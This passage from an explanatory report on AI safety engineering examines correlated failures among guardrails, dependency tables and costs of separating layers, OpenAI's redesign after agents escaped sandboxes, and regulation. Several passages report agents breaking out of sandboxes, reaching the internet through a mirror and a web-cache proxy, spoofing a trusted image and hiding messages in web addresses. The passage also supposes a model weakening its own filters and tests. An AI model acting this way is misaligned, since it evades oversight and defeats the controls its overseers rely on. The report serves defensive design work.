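In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the anti-missile experiment with the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

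| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program in a million cases | 702 | 387 |
| Cases on which two or more failed, if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better individually but gained less from voting, which cut their failures only to about a third. One program accounted for more than half of the failures, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 failures instead of 387.

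Including that program also makes the others look more independent than they were. It failed so often that it would be involved in about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. The 13 programs in Pascal had 419 joint failures, whereas the product rule predicts about 3.

Many programs failed on exactly the same cases, even when different agents had written them in different languages. Most of these programs had the same fault. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points are nearly in a line.

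Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle fault looks more like a mistake in geometry, since the specification requires a circle that contains the points. Clearer wording would help with an ambiguity, but a model that has learned the wrong formula may still use it.

#### A broader test

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, combined the rest into groups of three or five, and compared the benefit of voting with what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

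Single programs solved 88% of the problems completely, and a vote of five solved 91%, which was 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

The best single model, GPT-OSS, was right 98% of the time. No combination did better, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. This matters less for guardrails that can each block an action, since adding a guardrail can't undo another's block. Outvoting would matter if the coding-agent company let three judges decide by majority.

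Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistaken idea. Comparing programs only by which tests they fail can therefore make them look more diverse than they are.

Stronger models had more distinctive failures in this study, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models missed. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and both AI coding studies used short, self-contained problems. Larger programs leave more room for design choices, but also for misunderstanding what the customer wants.

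#### AI that writes its own safety tools

The experiments concern programs that do the same job, but in an AI company one model may write the agent's software, the filters around it and the tests for both. If the model lacks the information that a certain command can delete files, it may leave the command out of the filter and also fail to test for it. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. The same may be true of models, especially if one model writes both the programs and the tests.

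Anthropic has acknowledged a further risk, that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model in February 2026, the company disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software for evaluating that same model. A model with bad aims could weaken a filter and its tests on purpose, whereas the students in the 1980s had no reason to make their faults coincide. Neither of the coding experiments measures this risk, because both covered only unintentional mistakes.

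### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The easiest engineering rule to apply to AI safety is to add protection that works on a different principle, such as a sandbox for a service that already has classifiers. The lessons from Ariane 5 and Holesky also apply directly, because guardrails are software and can share requirements and settings.

Hardware faults don't adapt to the sensors that monitor them, so engineers can estimate β from past failures and expect it to stay roughly the same. Attackers and agents do adapt, so a low joint miss rate in last year's tests is weak evidence that the layers would catch an attack designed since then. Triton shows that older industries now face this problem too, and their β tables don't account for it.

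**Guardrails fail often enough to measure.** US regulators require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates. A guardrail that misses 5% of attacks fails far more often than a flight computer, so its developers can use a few thousand tests to measure how often it and another guardrail miss the same attack.

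**Guardrails have no exact specification.** Knight and Leveson could check 241 outputs against a reference program, but no such program can decide whether an agent should delete a folder, because the answer depends on what the customer wanted and what the folder contains. When two guardrails disagree, both may be following reasonable policies, so software has no single correct answer to check them against. Developers can still use back-to-back testing to find commands that people should review.

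This also makes shared misunderstandings harder to avoid. Teams that wrote reactor software from precise documents still inherited errors from them, and a guardrail's instructions are usually vaguer. For systems with doubtful requirements, Bishop recommends adding protection that works in a different way, rather than another program written to the same requirements. For the coding-agent company, a sandbox that can't reach customers' live databases would protect those databases even if every judge mistakenly approved a deletion.

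## How can an AI developer separate its safety layers, and what does it cost?

A developer can't remove every shared dependency, and some kinds of separation cost far more than others. The coding-agent company can decide where to start by listing what each safety layer depends on and working out what would happen if each dependency failed or an attacker took it over.

### A dependency table for the coding-agent service

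Suppose the company built its service for convenience. All the layers run in one cloud region, accept the same service key and install software from the same package mirror. One team maintains them. The company fine-tuned the two classifiers and the judge from the agent's base model and runs them on the agent's inference engine. Every guardrail fails closed.

In the table, "quiet" means at least one plausible fault or attack would defeat the layer without causing an error or alert. "Alarm" means staff would notice, and a dash means the layer doesn't depend on the part. The command runner is the software that passes commands to the sandbox and reports what ran.

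| Shared part | Input classifier | Judge | Output classifier | Sandbox | Monitor | Layers lost quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service key | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | 5 of 5 |
| Package mirror | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | 5 of 5 |
| Secrets service | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | 5 of 5 |
| Team | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | 5 of 5 |
| Base model and tokenizer | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | – | – | 3 of 5 |
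| Inference engine | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | – | – | 3 of 5 |
| Command runner | – | Quiet | – | – | Quiet | 2 of 5 |
| Cloud region | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet | 1 of 5 |

The cloud region affects every layer but ranks last because staff would notice most of the loss. They would not notice the loss of the monitor, because a stopped log store sends no alerts. A company that ranked parts only by how many layers they affect might buy a second cloud first and leave the shared key in place. Of the top four parts, the key and the mirror are the most urgent, because a thief can steal the key from any layer and an agent can reach the mirror from its sandbox.

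The company then makes three changes:

1. **Separate credentials and logs.** Each layer gets its own key. The monitor moves to another region and cloud account, with its own place to store secrets. Other layers can add records but can't change or delete them.
2. **A rule layer.** A small program with no outside packages blocks commands that match fixed patterns.
3. **A second network control.** It runs on different software outside the sandbox machines. It limits where both the sandboxes and the mirror can connect, and raises an alert if either tries to go elsewhere.

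| Shared part | Input classifier | Judge | Output classifier | Rule layer | Sandbox | Monitor | Layers lost quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | 6 of 6 |
| Secrets service | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | – | 5 of 6 |
| Package mirror | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | – | Alarm | Quiet | 4 of 6 |
| Base model and tokenizer | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | – | – | – | 3 of 6 |
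| Inference engine | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | – | – | – | 3 of 6 |
| Command runner | – | Quiet | – | Quiet | – | Quiet | 3 of 6 |
| Cloud region | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | – | 0 of 6 |
| Service key | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 of 6 |

The shared key no longer matters, but an attacker who breaks into the secrets service can still collect most of the separate keys. The command runner now affects three layers instead of two, because the rule layer reads the same reported command as the judge. Moving the monitor also means it can now fail while the agent keeps working, so the company should make the agent stop if it can't write to its log. The next easy step would be to install the guardrails' and monitor's software from a mirror that the sandboxes can't reach.

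The counts don't show how likely each fault is, and the table can include only the dependencies that someone thought to list.

### What each kind of separation removes

The table runs roughly from cheap to costly, though the order will vary between companies.

| Change | Shared cause it removes | What the layers still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials and log storage | One stolen key opens every layer, and an intruder can erase the logs | The service that issues keys, and any false record created before it reaches the log | More keys to manage |
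| Rule layer that uses no model | Faults in the base model, tokenizer and engine | The command text, and the authors' idea of what is dangerous | Constant upkeep |
| Two network controls run by different systems | A bug or wrong setting in one firewall | Every destination that both allow | Two sets of rules to keep consistent |
| Guard model from another family | The base model's weights, and often its tokenizer | Public training text, and commands that are hard for any model | More testing, and perhaps a weaker guardrail |
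| Different serving engine or cloud | Engine bugs and regional outages | Code copied between engines, and cryptography | Extra chips, delay and patches |
| Separate team | One group's mistaken assumptions and one administrator's access | The written requirements, and any AI tools both teams use | Salaries and slower changes |

The rule layer is the best value among the changes that target a model's blind spots, because in Yang's tests it shared far fewer misses with the judges than another vendor's judge did. It is less effective against unfamiliar commands.

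Two network controls help only if they cover the approved services as well as the sandbox. Otherwise an agent can bypass both through the mirror, the route OpenAI's agents took to the internet.

A separate team helps less if both teams write their code with the same model. The code will then have some defects that, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, no stage is well placed to see.

### What separation costs

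**Delay and computing power.** If moving the judge to another cloud adds 80 milliseconds to each check, a task with 200 commands takes 16 seconds longer. The judge also needs its own chips, which may sit idle while the agent's are overloaded. A probe avoids nearly all of this delay and extra computing because it reuses the agent's computation.

**Separation adds code to secure.** Suppose each serving engine has a 5% chance per year of a serious break-in. If the agent and the judge share one engine, that is also the chance that an attacker gets control of both. With two engines that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.25%, but the chance of at least one break-in rises to 9.75%. Separation therefore reduces the risk from attacks that must defeat every layer, but increases the risk from attacks that need only one. For example, a second copy of the logs makes it harder to destroy the evidence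 but gives thieves another place to steal customers' passwords.

**Patching takes longer** because each of the two engines needs its own updates. If the same staff take two days to test and install an urgent patch on each, the second engine remains exposed until the fourth day. One vendor may also release its fix months after another, as happened with ShadowMQ.

A less accurate judge can be the better addition to an input classifier if it fails independently of the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of attacks. Judge A also misses 5%, but the classifier misses half of those too, so 2.5% of attacks get past both. Judge B misses 40% but fails independently of the classifier, so only 2% get past both. However, if a fault disables the classifier, Judge B lets through 40% of attacks, while Judge A would let through 5%. Running both judges avoids this choice but costs more and blocks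 more harmless commands.

**Different readings of the same input.** Separate layers can interpret the same message differently, as in request smuggling, and so can two parts of one product. OpenAI's technical report explains how agents got its package service to store their own software image under a trusted image's name. The service interpreted their request one way when choosing where to store the image and another way when choosing where to fetch it from. The coding-agent company could create the same kind of gap by giving its rule layer and its sandbox different programs for reading commands. Reading each command once and sharing the result would be safer, as with normalizing text.

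Developers can also choose measures that are cheaper than separation. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its commercial coding product reduced agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by more than 99%. A company with a small budget might reasonably start there. But such instructions work only while the model follows them, so they can't replace a sandbox that contains the model when it ignores them.

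### When one shared part is safer than two

Two poor components can be less safe than one good one, even when an attacker has to defeat both. Suppose each poor component has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a tenth of those flaws come from a shared cause. Under the beta-factor model, the chance that both have a flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09², or about 1.8%. A single well-tested component with a 1% chance of a flaw would be safer. If the attacker needs a flaw in only one of the two poor components, the chance that there is one to use is about 18%.

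Sharing makes most sense for a part that is small, has a precise job, rarely changes and has survived many attempts to break it. A standard encryption library and a simple program that parses commands both fit this description. A base model doesn't, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs it might receive, and its mistakes usually don't trigger an error message. The company should therefore test one good encryption library thoroughly and spend its budget for diverse components on the layers that judge meaning.

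A shared part can also be necessary for control. If the agent, the judge and the sandboxes each had to be stopped through a separate system, a misbehaving agent could keep working while staff logged in to each one. A single emergency switch is better, as long as the agent can't reach it and staff test it regularly.

### OpenAI's redesign after the Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. It is rebuilding its research environment on the assumption that an agent may take over any single machine or service.

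**Virtual-machine sandboxes.** High-risk or untrusted code must now run in a virtual machine. The Stack, a technology news site, describes Google's gVisor as an intermediate option. It intercepts many of a container's requests before they reach the host's kernel, but an attacker could still break gVisor first and then the host. OpenAI chose microVMs, which are small virtual machines.

OpenAI's network isolation has two layers of controls, one belonging to the sandbox and the other to the surrounding cluster of machines. The company is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

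**Restricted or replaced support services.** High-risk work can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service. The only exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks.

Every OpenAI research environment will record the same minimum information about permissions, network traffic and the systems that manage machines. OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automatic tests of whether the controls still work.

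#### What remains shared

The web-content service needs the closest attention. In May, agents used an earlier service, WebCache, to create a proxy on Hugging Face's website that could fetch other pages for them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new arrangement uses the same software. A service that returns only stored pages would prevent agents from fetching pages this way, but they might still use it to communicate with each other. OpenAI describes agents in training that hid messages in web addresses recorded on a shared page.

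All environments deliberately share the monitoring baseline. If it doesn't record some kind of activity, that activity may go unnoticed everywhere, and a faulty sensor update could affect every environment, as CrowdStrike's did. But a common minimum makes it less likely that protections will be missing, as some of OpenAI's were in July when they weren't running. The decoys add some diversity because they detect an intruder without recognizing suspicious text or traffic.

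OpenAI's models are another shared dependency, because the company uses them to look for security flaws and to monitor other models' reasoning. A tester trained similarly to the agent may overlook the same flaws. This does little harm when both miss a flaw, but the agents in July searched in large numbers and for days, so they may find flaws that a shorter test doesn't.

The incident also showed that staff can be a weak point. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity, so human review in effect fails closed. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

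### How to test whether layers are separate

A dependency table records what staff believe, so the company needs to check it. The company can do this in a copy of the service with no customer data, by switching off one shared part at a time and sending both harmless and dangerous commands. Staff record which layers stop, whether anyone gets an alert and whether the agent keeps working. If they expected the agent to stop when its log store was switched off, but it keeps working, either the table or the configuration is wrong.

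Switching a part off doesn't reveal quiet faults, which need other tests:

- Try each layer's key on every other layer and list the ones that accept it.
- Put a harmless marked package in the mirror and see which machines install it.
- Make the serving engine return "safe" to every guardrail and see whether the rule layer or monitor reacts.
- Have the command runner report one harmless command while a different one runs, and check whether staff can find the mismatch.

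The company can also use the table to plan test attacks. For each row, it can disable all the layers marked "quiet" and measure how many attacks the remaining layers stop. For example, it can disable the base model's three guardrails and measure how many attacks the rule layer, sandbox and monitor still stop.

These tests need repeating because systems change. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create a security gap. The company plans to have its own models keep trying to break its most important protections.

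#### Counting joint misses

When the company runs its guardrails on the same test cases, the most useful result is the number of attacks that a new layer catches and the existing layers miss. Yang calculated this for every group of three judges, counting referrals to a human as misses. Depending on the group, the fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 more dangerous actions out of 560. A crude list of 50 text patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, but for each group, it caught two or three actions that the judges had missed. A company that rejected the list for its poor individual score would have missed those actions too.

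The tests also have to resemble real use. When Yang gave judges one action at a time instead of batches of ten, roughly one verdict in ten changed. Judges that run on different models still share a dependency if they all receive the same text. In one early set of tests, the software running them had added unrequested titles from the project's notes to the judges' instructions. Yang found this by checking what the judges had received, then repeated the tests without the titles. A few verdicts changed, but none of the main results did.

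Descriptions in the test cases can reveal the answer. A judge from DeepSeek missed none of the 87 dangerous actions in the cloud set when the cases included human-written descriptions, but it missed five without them, or seven if referrals count as misses. The coding-agent company should be especially careful with descriptions written by the agent, which could describe a harmful command as routine and mislead every judge at once.

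Recording which model answered each call, as Yang recommends, also shows which version a general model name referred to at the time. Yang requested DeepSeek's model as "deepseek-chat", and the replies showed that the version "deepseek-v4-flash" had answered all 1,638 calls. A general name can later point to a different version without any change in the company's settings. The company would then need to repeat its tests, because it had measured the joint miss rate with the old version.

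Joint misses are of little use for assessing very strong guardrails, and Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring correlated failure among such guardrails as an unsolved problem. On a model that refuses more readily, only the guard model became too strong to assess, and attacks on the other six layers still succeeded 5–50% of the time. They had predicted that most pairs of layers would become impossible to measure. The company can still switch off a strong guardrail and measure what the others catch, which shows how much protection it would lose if that guardrail went down.

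### Do any rules require separation?

#### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", so it would apply to the coding-agent company only if the company provided such a model itself.

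None of the measures on safety mitigations, security or model evaluations in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires safety layers to be independent, though several come close. The code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attack, and one example it gives is techniques that stop a model from subverting its other safeguards. Developers must also describe each safeguard's limitations to the EU's AI Office. They could meet this requirement more fully by reporting the cases that layers miss together as well as each layer's score.

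Other provisions would help an inspector find shared parts. Developers must report how they use a model to oversee or evaluate models, which could reveal that a model is checking itself. Under the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also keep a description of how software components feed into one another and give it to the AI Office on request. That description would cover part of a dependency table, but it doesn't have to show what a single failure would disable.

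The code requires tests of how far attackers or models have circumvented, deactivated or subverted the safeguards. It lists virtual machines as a way to keep a model from copying itself elsewhere, and it suggests outside security reviews for companies that lack the expertise. It also recommends intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, which could create a new shared dependency if a company installs the same product everywhere. However, the code doesn't require a single product, and companies can use alternatives that achieve the same purpose.

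The code is more explicit about separating people. A developer can meet the code's rules on responsibility by having an executive who monitors risk and isn't responsible for research or product development. This protects against commercial pressure, but it doesn't prevent someone from using one stolen key to open every layer.

#### Developers' frameworks and the White House accord

Many developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code, so a real developer that used it as a model would have to decide for itself whether to require independence between safety layers. OpenAI's conclusion that controls must be independent goes further than the code, but it comes from an incident report, not a binding rule.

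In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements.

The companies have agreed to publish a plan for their technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could still require separation in the January standards, for example through a dependency table and regular tests in which staff switch off each shared part.

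The accord's four layers of oversight can also share a dependency. The board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors who check them. If they all rely on the same company logs, a false entry can mislead all of them. A developer could reduce this risk by giving its auditor direct access to a second record that the team running the controls can't edit, such as readings from sensors on the host machines.
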